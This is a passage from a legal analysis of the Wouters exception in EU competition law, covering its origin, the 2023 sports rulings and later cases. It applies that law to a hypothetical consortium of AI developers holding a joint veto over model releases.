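# The Wouters exception in EU competition law, from its origin to the Superleague rulings and after, and whether joint control of AI releases could rely on it

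## How Article 101 works and where public-interest arguments can enter

The Wouters exception in European Union competition law lets a private agreement or rule that restricts competition escape the EU's ban on such restrictions if the restriction is a necessary and proportionate means to a legitimate public objective. It is named after a 2002 judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, about a Dutch bar rule that stopped advocates from forming partnerships with accountants. Since then, professional bodies and especially sports federations have relied on it. In December 2023 the Court narrowed the exception by ruling that it cannot cover the most harmful kind of restriction, and in 2026 it worked out some of the consequences in three football cases.

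The exception matters for artificial intelligence because some AI safety proposals require rivals to cooperate. Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & Antitrust*, worry that developers racing each other will underinvest in safety, and ask which forms of cooperation EU competition law would tolerate. A demanding form would be an AI release consortium, a hypothetical private body through which competing developers jointly decide whether a model may be released. Its main instrument would be a release veto, the power to stop a member from releasing its own model. Such an arrangement would plainly limit competition, but for a clear public purpose. Whether that purpose can excuse the limit depends on where the law allows public-interest arguments.

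### Who and what the article catches

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union has three paragraphs. Article 101(1) prohibits coordination between undertakings that has the restriction of competition as its object or effect, provided that it is capable of affecting trade between Member States. The coordination may take the form of an agreement, a decision by an association of undertakings or a concerted practice. Article 101(2) makes the prohibited agreements and decisions void. Article 101(3) allows an exemption for arrangements that bring economic benefits and meet four cumulative conditions. (The article carried the number 85 until 1999 and 81 until 2009, so older judgments cite it under those numbers.)

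An undertaking is any entity that carries on an economic activity, whatever its legal form. The Court of Justice of the European Union restated the settled test in *Case C-428/23* (2026), known as ROGON, a dispute between players' agents and the German football federation. The entity must offer goods or services on a market, but it need not seek a profit. A non-profit laboratory that sells access to its models would meet this test. As Hua and Belfield note, Article 101 does not cover agreements within a single corporate group, because it concerns coordination between independent firms.

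An association of undertakings is a body through which undertakings coordinate, such as a bar, a league or a trade association. It need not trade on its own account. The German federation brings together 27 football associations, whose members include clubs that sell tickets, sponsorship and merchandise, and the Court treated it as an association of undertakings. A body does not necessarily lose that status by filling its board with outsiders. In *MasterCard and Others v Commission* (2014), the card network argued that most of its directors had had no link to any bank since its stock-market listing. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected the argument because the banks still took part collectively in the essential decisions about the network, and their interests coincided with MasterCard's on the fees in dispute. An AI release consortium might therefore still be an association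 of undertakings even if it appointed independent experts to separate itself from its members.

The form of the coordination hardly matters under Article 101. A concerted practice is cooperation that falls short of an agreement but replaces the risks of competition. Hua and Belfield add that gentlemen's agreements and agreements the parties never carry out also count. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *CD Tondela and Others* (2026), the clubs agreed by videoconference in April 2020 not to hire any player who had terminated his contract because of the pandemic, and the Portuguese league announced the pact in a press release.

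Article 101 does not apply to independent conduct. A firm may watch its competitors and adapt to what they do, provided that it decides for itself. A developer that withholds a model on its own judgment therefore does not infringe Article 101, even if its rivals independently decide the same. The article applies once they promise one another to withhold.

The condition about trade between Member States rarely excludes a case from Article 101. The German federation's rules covered only Germany, but they met the condition because they might have deterred agents from other Member States from offering their services there. The article also applies to companies based outside the EU, including in California, if they have customers in the EU.

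### Object, effect and consequences

A restriction by object is coordination that is, by its nature, so harmful to competition that no one has to prove its effects. A typical example is an agreement between rival supermarket chains to set a minimum price for milk.

A restriction by effect is coordination that falls under Article 101 only because it has been shown to have actual or potential effects on competition. Suppose a supermarket's lease in a shopping centre allows it to stop the landlord from renting other units to rival grocers. The clause may shut competitors out of the town if there are no other good sites nearby, but it may do no harm if there are plenty.

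Courts examine the object first, and the effects only if they find no anticompetitive object. For most of the article's history, this distinction mainly determined how much an authority had to prove. Since the 2023 rulings, it has also determined whether the Wouters exception is available.

A prohibited agreement is automatically void, without a prior decision by any authority. This is both a practical and a legal weakness for a release veto, because a member could ignore the void rule and no court would enforce it.

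The European Commission, the EU's executive and main competition enforcer, can impose fines for infringing Article 101, and national competition authorities also apply the article. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 1/2003* (2003), which governs enforcement, caps the Commission's fine at 10% of an undertaking's total worldwide turnover in the preceding business year. Where an association's infringement relates to its members' activities, the cap is 10% of the combined turnover of all members active on the affected market. If the association cannot pay, it must call on its members for contributions. If they do not contribute in time, the Commission can collect first from the undertakings whose representatives sat on the association's decision-making bodies and then from other members active on that market, up to 10% of each one's own turnover. The Commission cannot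 collect from a member that shows it never implemented the decision and either did not know of it or actively distanced itself from it before the investigation began.

Private claims for damages can exceed any fine. Hua and Belfield point to *Merricks v Mastercard*, a British action for £14 billion on behalf of 46 million consumers, which followed a Commission decision that had imposed no fine at all. (The figure is what the claimant sought, not what consumers received.)

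Firms also have to judge their own position. Before 2004 they could notify an agreement to the Commission and ask for an exemption. Now an agreement's lawfulness depends on whether it satisfies Article 101(3), and no decision is needed. The regulation still lets the Commission declare, on its own initiative and where the EU's public interest requires it, that Article 101 does not apply to a given agreement, but the parties have no right to demand this.

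### Four points of entry

A public-interest argument can come in at four points, which a court reaches in this order.

| Argument | Who bears the burden | Can it help if the conduct restricts competition by object? |
|---|---|---|
| The rule is not economic activity, or is an act of public authority | The party alleging the infringement | Yes |
| The agreement does not restrict competition | The party alleging the infringement | The question does not arise |
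| The Wouters exception applies | The party relying on the exception | No |
| The Article 101(3) exemption applies | The party relying on the exemption | Yes |

The first argument is that competition law does not apply to the rule. In sport, the Court accepts this only for rules adopted solely on non-economic grounds and of interest only to the sport itself, such as the exclusion of foreign players from national teams. A professional body also falls outside Article 101 when it exercises powers typical of a public authority, or regulatory power that a Member State has expressly conferred on it, so long as it must act in the general interest and under the state's effective control. At the hearing in ROGON, the German Government said that the legislature had given the football federation no such express authorisation, and the federation's rules remained subject to Article 101. Formally, the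 party alleging an infringement must show that an undertaking or an association of undertakings acted, but in practice a body that claims public power will have to identify the law that conferred it.

At the second point, where a court asks whether an agreement restricts competition by object, public purposes count for much less than one might expect. The court considers the agreement's objective aims, meaning what it is directed at from the standpoint of competition, and the parties' good motives do not settle the matter. In *Tondela*, the Court of Justice distinguished aims that themselves favour competition from those that are legitimate but neutral towards it, a distinction that matters a good deal for safety agreements.

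A court needs the Wouters exception only when the first two arguments have failed. The conduct then restricts competition by effect, but it escapes Article 101(1) if it pursues a legitimate objective by means that are suitable, necessary and proportionate. Under *Tondela*, the party that invokes the exception must prove every condition with convincing arguments and evidence. This is slightly odd, because the exception belongs to Article 101(1) and the regulation makes the accuser prove an infringement of that article. Recital 5 of the regulation, in EU Monitor's *Regulation 2003/1*, offers a way to reconcile the two, since it requires an undertaking that raises a defence against a finding of infringement to prove it. Kalintiri, in *The Allocation of the Legal Burden of Proof in Article 101 TFEU*, describes the regulation's division of the burden as a "clear" rule with not-so-clear implications,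 and the exception is an example of this.

The Article 101(3) exemption, by contrast, applies to agreements that fall under the prohibition. It lifts the prohibition if the agreement contributes to production or to technical or economic progress and gives consumers a fair share of the benefit. Public safety is not on that list, so the parties have to express it in those terms. Unlike the Wouters exception, the exemption can also cover restrictions by object, although Hua and Belfield think success is difficult in such cases.

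### A different doctrine: commercial ancillary restraints

Scholars often call the Wouters exception the doctrine of regulatory ancillary restraints, which can be confused with the older rule on commercial ancillary restraints. The older rule applies to restrictions without which a lawful business deal, such as the sale of a company, could not work, regardless of any public interest.

The standard example is the non-compete clause, and the leading authority is the judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union in *Remia* (11 July 1985). Nutricia, a Dutch maker of health and baby food, sold its sauce-making subsidiary Remia back to its former owner in 1979 and promised to stay out of the Dutch sauce market for ten years. The Court considered what would have happened without such a promise. A seller knows the business in detail and could win back its old customers at once, leaving the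 buyer with little of value, so nobody would buy. In principle, then, the clause makes the sale possible, and the sale adds a competitor to the market. But the clause must be necessary to the transfer, and its duration and scope must be strictly limited to that purpose. The Commission had accepted four years, two for launching a new brand and two for securing the customers, and the Court dismissed the challenge to that figure. According to Matheson's *Non-compete clauses*, the Commission's current notice generally allows three years where the buyer acquires know-how along with goodwill, and two where it acquires goodwill alone.

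The test for necessity is strict. MasterCard argued that its interchange fees, which pass between the shopper's bank and the shop's bank on a card payment, were necessary to its payment system, and that it was enough if the system would be difficult to run without them. The Court of Justice held that the main operation must be impossible without the restriction, not just harder or less profitable. In *Online accommodation reservation platforms* (2024), the Court held that clauses like Booking.com's, which stopped hotels from undercutting the prices on its platform, cannot in principle be ancillary restraints.

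This doctrine is in one respect more permissive than the Wouters exception, because a court judges the restriction together with the deal it serves, even if the restriction would look prohibited in isolation. If one sauce maker simply promised to leave the Dutch market to another for some years, that would look very much like market sharing, but the same promise can be lawful as part of a genuine sale. The doctrine would probably be of little use to an AI release consortium. It applies only when the restriction is secondary to a separate lawful operation, and in a consortium formed to decide on releases, the veto is the main operation.

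### Why the Court so often leaves the outcome open

*Remia* and *MasterCard* began as challenges to Commission decisions, so the EU courts could decide the outcome themselves. Many of the other cases on the Wouters exception reached the Court of Justice through requests for a preliminary ruling. In this procedure, a national court suspends its case and asks the Court how to interpret EU law. An Advocate General, an independent adviser to the Court, may first propose an answer in a published opinion. The Court then interprets the law, and the national court applies that interpretation to the facts and gives judgment.

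This can take years. Germany's Federal Court of Justice referred its questions in ROGON in June 2023 and received its answer in July 2026.

The Court does not decide the facts in these proceedings, but the Wouters exception depends on them: whether a measure works, whether a milder one would work as well, and how much competition survives. The Court may give guidance, sometimes so specific that it leaves little to decide. In *Tondela* it said that the clubs' pact must count as a restriction by object unless a specific examination of its content, aims and context shows otherwise. It then listed several circumstances that might do so, but left the decision entirely to the Portuguese court. In ROGON it held that the exception was "capable of applying" to the federation's rules on agents, which removes one objection to those rules but does not make them lawful. The German court still has to decide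 whether they restrict competition by object and, if they do not, whether the federation has proved that they are necessary and proportionate.

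## Wouters and Meca-Medina: how the exception was made

The Court of Justice decided the outcome itself in both cases that created the Wouters exception, and each time it upheld the restrictive rule, first one from a bar association and then one from the Olympic movement. The Court said little about why public-interest arguments belong inside Article 101(1), and lawyers still disagree about what kind of exception it made.

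### The advocates and the accountants

The European Court of Justice's *Wouters v Algemene Raad van de Nederlandse Orde van Advocaten* (2002) began with two Dutch advocates who wanted to practise in partnership with firms from the large accountancy networks. Mr Wouters, a partner in Arthur Andersen's tax consultancy, told the Rotterdam bar authorities in late 1994 that he meant to practise there under the Arthur Andersen name. Mr Savelbergh had similar plans with a tax subsidiary of Price Waterhouse. A 1993 regulation of the Dutch Bar allowed advocates to form partnerships with notaries, tax consultants and patent agents, but not with accountants, and both tax firms belonged to groups that included accountants. The authorities refused the two plans in 1995. The advocates appealed, and the dispute eventually reached the Dutch Council of State, which sent nine questions to the Court of Justice.

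The Court of Justice held that competition law applied to the ban, although a lower Dutch court had held otherwise because the Bar was a public body with a statutory task. Advocates charge fees and bear the loss if their costs exceed their income, so they are undertakings. The Bar's governing bodies consisted entirely of advocates elected by advocates, and the statute set no specific public-interest criteria for their regulations. The ban was therefore a decision of an association of undertakings.

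The German Government warned that this finding would call all professional regulation into question, since rules would be valid only if the Commission exempted them. The Court replied that a Member State can avoid this by setting the public-interest criteria itself and keeping the final decision. Otherwise, the Commission could exempt a whole class of such rules by regulation.

The advocates argued first that the ban had an anticompetitive object. By their account, the Bar had no objection in principle to accountants until 1991, when it received the first request and hurriedly amended its rules. Its head at the time had compared a partnership between a law firm and a giant accountancy firm to the marriage of a mouse and an elephant. The Court did not answer this argument separately. Stephen Weatherill notes in *Changing the law without admitting it* (Kluwer Competition Law Blog) that the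 Court preferred to treat the ban as a restriction by effect.

The Court agreed with the advocates that the ban had the effect of restricting competition. Business clients often need a lawyer and an accountant for the same matter, and a joint firm could offer them a single point of contact, new services and perhaps lower costs. The Court accepted that allowing partnerships without limit might also have reduced competition, because five firms dominated accountancy and might have drawn the fragmented legal profession into a few large groups. But less extreme measures could have dealt with that danger, and the Bar had banned every partnership with accountants, whatever the size of the firms.

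### How the ban survived

The exception begins at paragraph 97 of the Wouters judgment, where the Court observed that not every decision restricting the parties' freedom of action falls under the prohibition. The first step is to look at the overall context in which the association took the decision or in which the decision takes effect, and particularly at its objectives. Here the objectives concerned rules on professional ethics, qualifications, supervision and liability, meant to assure clients and the justice system of integrity and experience. The second step is to ask whether the restrictive effects are inherent in pursuing those objectives.

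To answer that, the Court compared the two professions under Dutch law. An advocate had to act independently and in the client's sole interest, avoid conflicts of interest and observe strict professional secrecy. An accountant auditing a company had to give outsiders an opinion on the reliability of its accounts, and had no comparable duty of secrecy. If an advocate advised a company on a sale and an accountant in the same partnership then had to certify the accounts that recorded it, the advocate would have to keep the client's secrets while a partner reported on the same transaction to third parties. The Bar could conclude that advocates in such a firm might no longer be able to do their job properly.

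Finally, the Court considered whether the ban was necessary. Some Member States allowed these partnerships, but the Court did not take this as proof that the Dutch ban was unnecessary, because each country may organise its legal profession differently. The Bar was entitled to think that less restrictive means would not achieve its aims in the Netherlands. The ban did not go beyond what was necessary, so it did not infringe Article 101(1).

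The Court found that less extreme measures could have protected competition among law firms, but accepted that they would not have protected secrecy. A limit on the size of partner firms, for example, would have preserved competition but not secrecy, since a small accountancy firm also has to certify accounts.

The Court also reviewed the ban leniently, holding only that the Bar "could reasonably have considered" it necessary, not that it was necessary. Janssen and Kloosterhuis, in *The Wouters case law, special for a different reason?*, call this a "marginal" assessment and note that the Court did not repeat the word "reasonably" in the later judgments they examined, which run to 2014.

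The judgment's timing helped its reception. It came in February 2002, soon after the collapse of Enron, an energy company audited by Arthur Andersen. UN News' *UN rights expert welcomes European court judgment on lawyer-accountant partnerships* (2002) reported that the United Nations expert on the independence of judges and lawyers thought the ruling even more significant in light of the Enron case and its alleged conflicts of interest.

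### The swimmers and the threshold

In *Meca-Medina and Majcen v Commission* (2006), the European Court of Justice extended the exception, which had applied to the professions, to sport. David Meca-Medina and Igor Majcen, both professional long-distance swimmers, came first and second in a World Cup event in Brazil in January 1999. Both tested positive for nandrolone, an anabolic substance. The human body can produce nandrolone, so the sporting authorities treated its presence in men as doping only above 2 nanograms per millilitre of urine. Meca-Medina's level was 9.7 and Majcen's was 3.9. The international swimming federation suspended them for four years. In January 2000, experiments showed that a person could exceed the limit after eating certain foods, such as boar meat, and the Court of Arbitration for Sport eventually reduced the suspension to two years.

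The swimmers then complained to the Commission. They argued that the threshold was a concerted practice between the International Olympic Committee (IOC) and its 27 accredited laboratories, that it had no scientific basis, and that it could exclude innocent athletes. The Commission applied *Wouters* and rejected the complaint. The swimmers challenged that decision, but the Court of First Instance (now the General Court) dismissed their case on a ground that would have put many sporting rules outside competition law, so that *Wouters* would not have applied to them either.

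The Treaty's free-movement rules protect the movement of goods, people and services between Member States. The Court of Justice had held in earlier cases that these rules do not affect questions of purely sporting interest. The lower court placed the doping rules in that category and inferred that competition law could not apply to them either.

The Court of Justice called this an error of law. Swimming for a living is an economic activity, so the rules that govern it must satisfy each part of the Treaty separately. Even if a rule does not restrict free movement, and even if a federation labels it as sporting, it must still be checked against the conditions of Article 101.

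The Court set the lower court's judgment aside, decided the case itself and applied the *Wouters* test, adding that the restrictive effects must also be proportionate to the objectives. The swimmers did not deny that anti-doping rules protect fair competition, athletes' health and the integrity of sport, though they argued that the rules also served the IOC's commercial interests. The Court held that penalties were inherent in the rules because they are needed to enforce a doping ban. But an unjustified penalty could exclude an innocent athlete from competition, so the rules had to be limited to what was necessary for the proper conduct of sport. They could be excessive if the threshold for doping was too low or the penalties were too severe.

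The swimmers established neither, and they lost. In all the studies published by 1999, average natural production was a twentieth of the threshold, and the highest value observed was nearly a third below it. The swimmers said that an expert had reported the boar-meat problem as early as 1993, but nobody had established that most scientists accepted it at the relevant time, and studies made after the Commission's decision could not affect its legality. The swimmers also did not say where the threshold should have been or argue that the penalties were excessive.

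The judgment supports the threshold less strongly than it may seem to, because the swimmers were attacking a Commission decision and so had to show that the Commission had made a manifest error. In a direct dispute between an athlete and a federation, the federation would now have to prove that its threshold was necessary, under the burden of proof that the Court set out in *Tondela*. The Court judged the threshold by what scientists knew when the authorities applied it, and that approach to scientific uncertainty does carry over.

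### The test after the two cases

After 2006, the argument for a restrictive rule ran as follows.

1. An agreement between undertakings, or a decision of an association of undertakings, limits someone's freedom of action and can harm competition.
2. This does not yet decide whether Article 101(1) prohibits it. A court must consider the context of the rule and, in particular, its objectives.
3. The rule pursues a legitimate objective, such as the proper practice of law or the fair conduct of sport.
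4. The restrictive effects are inherent in the pursuit of that objective.
5. The effects are proportionate to the objective and go no further than necessary.
6. The rule therefore falls outside Article 101(1) and does not need an Article 101(3) exemption.

Inherence and proportionality are separate requirements. Van Rompuy (2024), in *EU Court of Justice Delineates the Scope of the Wouters Exception*, equates inherence with suitability (the restriction helps to achieve the objective) and necessity with the absence of less restrictive means. A lifetime ban for a first doping offence would probably deter doping, but it would fail the necessity requirement if a shorter ban worked as well.

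The Court gave no list of legitimate objectives and did not say whether a body without a statutory mandate had to meet extra conditions. It did not announce until 2023 that the exception covers only restrictions by effect.

### What kind of rule is it?

The Court found that the Dutch ban restricted competition but held that it did not infringe Article 101(1), which leaves a gap in the reasoning. In an early article on *Wouters*, Deards explained the result by saying that any restriction was in the public interest, but Article 101(1) does not mention the public interest. Scholars have tried to fill the gap in several ways.

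Some commentators saw a European "rule of reason". The term comes from the United States, where the Sherman Act prohibits restraints of trade without providing for exemptions. American courts made the prohibition workable by weighing an agreement's benefits for competition against its harm. Advocate General Philippe Léger discussed the European counterpart in his opinion in *Wouters*, which the European Court of Justice (2001) published seven months before the judgment. In a few cases, he wrote, the Court had let a clause escape Article 101(1) because the agreement as a whole promoted competition. Examples include the seller's non-compete promise in *Remia*, the clauses essential to a franchise, and a purchasing cooperative's rule against joining rival cooperatives.

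In all of those cases, however, the benefit was more competition. The Dutch Bar defended its ban as a way to protect advocates' independence. The Luxembourg Government argued that the ban also helped competition by preventing legal services from being concentrated in a few large firms, but the Court answered that milder measures could do that. This left little competitive benefit to outweigh the harm. Komninos (2005), in *Non-competition Concerns*, adds that the Court of First Instance had already held in *Métropole Télévision* (2001) that pro-competitive and anticompetitive effects may be weighed only under Article 101(3). He concludes that *Wouters* did not introduce a rule of reason in the antitrust sense, which seems right.

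Free-movement law offers a closer match. In *Cassis de Dijon* (1979), the Court considered a German rule that kept a French liqueur off the market because it contained too little alcohol. The Court held that a Member State may rely on public-interest grounds beyond those listed in Article 36 of the Treaty to defend a rule that hinders trade. The Kluwer Competition Law Blog article describes the Wouters exception as functionally equivalent to *Cassis*. *Wouters* similarly widened the justifications available to private regulators beyond Article 101(3).

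The text of *Wouters* supports this account. The European Court of Justice relied repeatedly on *Reisebüro Broede*, a free-movement case about a law that reserved judicial debt recovery to lawyers. When the Court turned to the claim that the ban also hindered free movement, it referred back to the reasons it had given under competition law.

The main objection to this account is that free-movement law mostly restrains governments, which are accountable for their view of the public interest, whereas Article 101 restrains firms. Léger quoted another Advocate General, Francis Jacobs, who presumed that private economic actors normally make agreements in their own interest, not the public's. Komninos fears that firms engaged in anticompetitive practices would become guardians of the public interest. The Court has a partial answer, because free-movement law also binds private bodies that regulate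 work collectively, as it confirmed in both cases. That answer suits bar councils and sports federations better than ordinary competitors. *Meca-Medina* is also evidence against a simple transfer from free-movement law, since the Court there refused to apply a free-movement category in competition law.

The third account treats the exception as related to the doctrine of commercial ancillary restraints. The competition scholar Richard Whish called it "regulatory ancillarity". According to the Competition Bulletin's *Anticompetitive behaviour by professional regulators* (2013), he saw it as a standalone doctrine that lets courts overlook the incidental anticompetitive effects of measures that are primarily regulatory. The ban on partnerships served the Bar's task of regulating advocates, just as a non-compete clause serves the sale of a business. Pablo Ibáñez Colomo, in Chillin'Competition's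 *Legitimate aims and restrictions by object (I)*, goes further and sees no fundamental difference between the two doctrines. In both, he argues, the Court accepts that an agreement affects some parameter of competition without having restrictive effects in the legal sense. The Court's citations give this some support, because in both *Wouters* and *Meca-Medina* it drew its necessity requirement from the case about the purchasing cooperative.

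A reader of the blog replied that the Court had expressly found an adverse effect on competition in *Wouters* and had upheld the ban despite it. Ibáñez Colomo answered that the Court has also cleared selective distribution systems, in which a manufacturer supplies only approved dealers, while acknowledging that they raise prices. His answer shows that the Court can use the word "restriction" loosely, but the two doctrines still differ in strictness. The Dutch ban would fail the strict necessity test from *MasterCard*, because the legal profession can exist without such a ban, as it did in other Member States. Van Rompuy also observes that the Court of Justice has never linked the two doctrines.

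Whish's version also includes the Dutch legislature's grant of regulatory power to the Bar, which may explain the leniency. Janssen and Kloosterhuis describe a two-stage balancing act in which the legislature first decides that a profession needs rules against certain risks of unrestricted competition, and a court then checks only whether a particular rule is reasonable. This account fits the Bar well but the IOC poorly, because no legislature had put the IOC in charge of doping. Janssen and Kloosterhuis treat *Meca-Medina* as a different kind of case, closer to commercial ancillary restraints, because the Court considered the needs of sport itself and not those of consumers or the public. But the Court cited and applied the *Wouters* test in that case.

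### Should the public interest count here at all?

A broader criticism applies whichever account is right. Léger argued that the Treaty separates the prohibition in Article 101(1) from the derogations. These include Article 101(3) and what is now Article 106(2), which covers undertakings entrusted with services of general economic interest. If courts weigh the public interest under Article 101(1), these provisions lose much of their effect, and the parties avoid the conditions attached to them. Léger considered the ban itself lawful, according to the European Court of Justice's press release on his opinion, but thought that any public-interest justification had to come from the derogations.

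In 2002 the Court had a practical reason to avoid Article 101(3). Only the Commission could grant an exemption, so the Dutch Council of State could not have used that provision to save the ban. National courts have been able to apply Article 101(3) since 2004, but the Court has kept the exception. As Janssen and Kloosterhuis conclude, the old procedure cannot explain the later cases.

A better defence is that Article 101(3) does not fit every public interest. It requires that consumers receive a fair share of the benefit, and Komninos takes "consumers" to mean the actual consumers of the product, not society at large. Economic arguments can still bring some professional rules within the provision. Janssen and Kloosterhuis explain that clients often cannot judge a lawyer's work even after paying for it, so they may choose the cheapest lawyer, which gives good lawyers less reason to maintain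 their standards. A rule that guarantees quality corrects this market failure and benefits clients, and that benefit can count under Article 101(3). But the Court also relied on the sound administration of justice, which matters to people who never hire a lawyer.

Komninos proposes to leave Article 101 intact and weigh it as a whole against the competing public interest, much as constitutional courts reconcile conflicting rights. This would keep competition analysis free of other values. But he would have only courts do this weighing, whereas in *Meca-Medina* the Commission had applied the *Wouters* test itself, with the Court's approval.

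One can also object that legislatures should make these choices. The Court explained in *Wouters* how a state can take responsibility for professional rules, which the Netherlands had not done. Under the exception, the Court let a body of advocates decide what their independence required and gave it the benefit of the doubt. The usual reply is that a profession knows its own risks better than a ministry does and can adapt its rules faster. That reply is fairly convincing where a statute gives the body its task and the government can annul its rules, as it could in the Netherlands, but much less so where competitors appoint themselves.

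These accounts also affect how one sees the limit the Court set out in 2023. Ibáñez Colomo thinks a restriction that is genuinely necessary for a legitimate aim cannot have an anticompetitive object, so in his view the Court merely stated what had been implicit. Weatherill and Van Rompuy, who stress the likeness to free-movement law, think the limit changed the exception.

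## The 2023 rulings: no exception for restrictions by object

On 21 December 2023 the Court of Justice, sitting as a Grand Chamber of 15 judges, decided three disputes about the rules of sports federations. It held that the Wouters exception does not cover restrictions by object. Until then, a federation could start by defending the purpose of its rule. Now a court must first decide whether the rule restricts competition by object. If it does, the federation cannot use the exception, however good the rule's purpose.

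### Football: approval from a competitor

Six English, three Spanish and three Italian clubs planned a new competition, the Super League, through a Spanish company. FIFA, which governs football worldwide, and UEFA, which governs it in Europe, opposed the plan. *EU competition law after the Grand Chamber's December 2023 sports trilogy* (Monti, 2024) recounts that in January 2021 FIFA and the regional confederations announced they would not recognise such a league and would bar clubs and players who joined it from FIFA and UEFA competitions. In April, UEFA and several national associations repeated the threat and added that the players might miss the World Cup. The company sued in the Madrid Commercial Court, which referred the case to the EU Court of Justice in May.

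FIFA and UEFA based the threats on their statutes. FIFA's statutes prohibited international leagues formed without its consent and barred affiliated teams from playing unaffiliated ones without its approval. UEFA's gave it sole jurisdiction to organise or abolish international club competitions in Europe, apart from FIFA's own. According to the Madrid court, no criteria or procedures governed how the two bodies used these powers. Both also organise competitions and sell the media rights, so anyone who wanted to start a league had to ask a competitor for permission.

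In *European Superleague Company*, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2023) focused on this conflict of interest. A body that competes in a market and decides who else may enter it can keep rivals out or favour its own business. The Court drew this principle largely from cases about state monopolies. In *GB-Inno-BM* (1991), for example, Belgium's telephone operator sold telephones and checked whether other firms' telephones met the required standards. A post on EU Law Analysis (2024) points out that the Court also cited a case about the management of ports, so the principle is part of general internal-market law and not a special rule for sport.

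Monti objects to the way the Court borrowed this strict standard from older cases. In those cases, the state was liable for giving a market participant the power to exclude others, even if the participant had never used it. The *Superleague* judgment extended the standard to dominant firms that acquire such a power by their own conduct. It did so in a single paragraph, where the Court called the requirements "all the more necessary" for such firms. Monti welcomes the result for self-regulating bodies but thinks the extension needed more justification, since nothing in the paragraph confines it to sport. The Court could have answered that a power firms acquire by their own conduct deserves at least as much suspicion as one granted by a legislature.

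### What an approval system must contain

The Court accepted that federations may require prior approval for new competitions and penalise those who ignore the requirement. International football needs common rules and a shared calendar, and its competitions should reward sporting merit. FIFA and UEFA infringed the law because nothing limited their discretion. A federation in their position must meet several conditions to use these powers lawfully.

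- Its criteria for approval must be transparent, clear and precise, and it must set them out in an accessible form before it applies them.
- It must not discriminate. It may not ask more of outsiders than of its own competitions, and it may not set the same requirements for everyone if outsiders could hardly meet them.
- It must set time limits for applications and decisions, and these must not keep a rival out of the market.
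- Its penalties must follow clear criteria and be proportionate, in each case, to the nature, duration and seriousness of the breach.
- Its decisions must be open to effective review.

The second condition requires more than applying the same rules to everyone. If UEFA required every organiser to have 50 national associations as members, the rule would apply to all organisers, but only UEFA could meet it.

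Approval rules without such a framework restrict competition by object. The Court of Justice reasoned that they allow a federation to shut out even an equally efficient organiser, or at least to block new formats. Clubs and players then lose the chance to take part in those competitions, and spectators the chance to watch them. Penalties on clubs and players make entry even harder, because a new league cannot start without them. FIFA and UEFA had no legal monopoly, but this made no difference because in practice nobody could run a viable competition outside their system. FIFA and UEFA applied the unlawful rules when they publicly threatened penalties.

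The Court did not decide whether FIFA and UEFA had to accept this league. Its press release, *The FIFA and UEFA rules on prior approval of interclub football competitions* (2023), said that such a project did not have to be approved. Weatherill, on the Kluwer Competition Law Blog, infers that a federation with a proper procedure could still refuse a closed league, in which clubs keep their places whatever their results. If he is right, the quality of the procedure helps determine whether an approval rule has an anticompetitive object, and so whether the exception is available. This matters for a release veto, which would give AI developers a similar power over one another's products.

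According to *European Super League Company and the (New) Law of European Football*, Advocate General Rantos, who advised the Court, compared UEFA's system to non-compete and exclusivity clauses backed by penalties and considered it a restriction by effect. He then applied the exception and argued that aims such as participation based on sporting results could justify the refusal to recognise the league. The Court did not reach that question because it classified the rules as a restriction by object.

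In May 2024, the Madrid Commercial Court held that FIFA and UEFA had abused their dominant position and ordered them to stop. It did not order them to approve the Super League, whose promoters had by then abandoned the original plan. The Provincial Court of Madrid dismissed the appeals in October 2025.

### Skating: bans and private arbitration

*International Skating Union v European Commission* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2023) concerned a similar system in a smaller sport. The International Skating Union (ISU) governs figure skating and speed skating worldwide, and also organises the European and World Championships. Other organisers needed its permission to hold international events, and its rules penalised skaters who took part in unauthorised ones. Two professional speed skaters complained to the Commission. In December 2017 the Commission found that the rules restricted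 competition by object and ordered the ISU to end the infringement, but imposed no fine. The General Court upheld that finding in 2020, and the Court of Justice dismissed the ISU's appeal.

The permission rule and the penalties depended on each other. As Monti explains, the ISU could not have made outside organisers apply for permission if they had been free to hire its skaters. He also sees good reasons for a permission rule, which can ensure that organisers have safety measures and prevent events that exist mainly for betting and might damage the sport's image. But the ISU's rules were not verifiably tied to a specific objective and left the ISU free to decide as it liked. The EU courts also found no criteria to keep the penalties objective and proportionate.

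The Court also considered the ISU's rule that disputes go exclusively to the Court of Arbitration for Sport in Lausanne. It accepted arbitration in principle, but held that review is effective only if the court reviewing the awards can enforce EU competition law and refer questions to the Court of Justice. Swiss courts cannot make such references. The Court therefore restored the Commission's finding, which the General Court had annulled, that the arbitration rules reinforced the infringement. A private body that polices a market in the EU does not meet this condition if only courts outside the EU can review its arbitration awards.

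### Home-grown players: eight in a list of 25

The third case was about how clubs compete for players. UEFA required each club in its competitions to include at least eight home-grown players in its list of 25. A player of any nationality counted as home-grown if he had trained for at least three years between the ages of 15 and 21 with his club or another club in the same national association. Four of the eight had to have trained with the club itself. The Belgian association adopted similar rules. A player and the club Royal Antwerp challenged them before the Belgian Court of Arbitration for Sport, lost, and then went to a court in Brussels.

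The Court of Justice left the Belgian court to decide whether these rules restricted competition by object. It considered it legitimate for associations to regulate the composition of teams, because sport depends on a degree of equal opportunity. But the rules limited clubs' ability to compete by recruiting talent wherever it was trained. The Court told the Belgian court to pay particular attention to the proportion of players affected, which was just under a third of UEFA's list. The Belgian court also had to consider whether the rules divided the market along national borders, since they counted training anywhere in Belgium but none abroad.

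Under the formal ruling in *Royal Antwerp* (2023), the associations may justify rules that restrict competition only by effect if they show, with convincing arguments and evidence, that the rules are necessary for a legitimate objective. For rules that restrict competition by object, they can rely only on the Article 101(3) exemption.

The same rules also hindered the free movement of workers, and on that question the Court was more open to the associations' purpose. The associations may argue that the rules encourage clubs to recruit and train young players, without a prior inquiry into the rules' object or effect. They need not prove in advance that training will increase by a measurable amount, as long as the rules create real and significant incentives. The same purpose could therefore justify the rules under free-movement law even if it could not support the Wouters exception under competition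 law.

Monti warns that an association that proves efficiency gains, as Article 101(3) requires, may undermine its defence under free-movement law, which rejects purely economic justifications. This probably overstates the difficulty, because a training rule can have both economic and social benefits, and the association can plead the economic ones under Article 101(3) and the social ones under free-movement law. It would still have to prepare a separate defence under each body of law.

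The case then returned to the Brussels court, which still had to decide whether the rules restricted competition by object or by effect. Wathelet, Budzinski and Picod (2026) suggest in *The Royal Antwerp FC Judgment (C-680/21)* that the judgment may prove the most structurally significant of the three rulings, with consequences well beyond home-grown players.

### The new order of analysis

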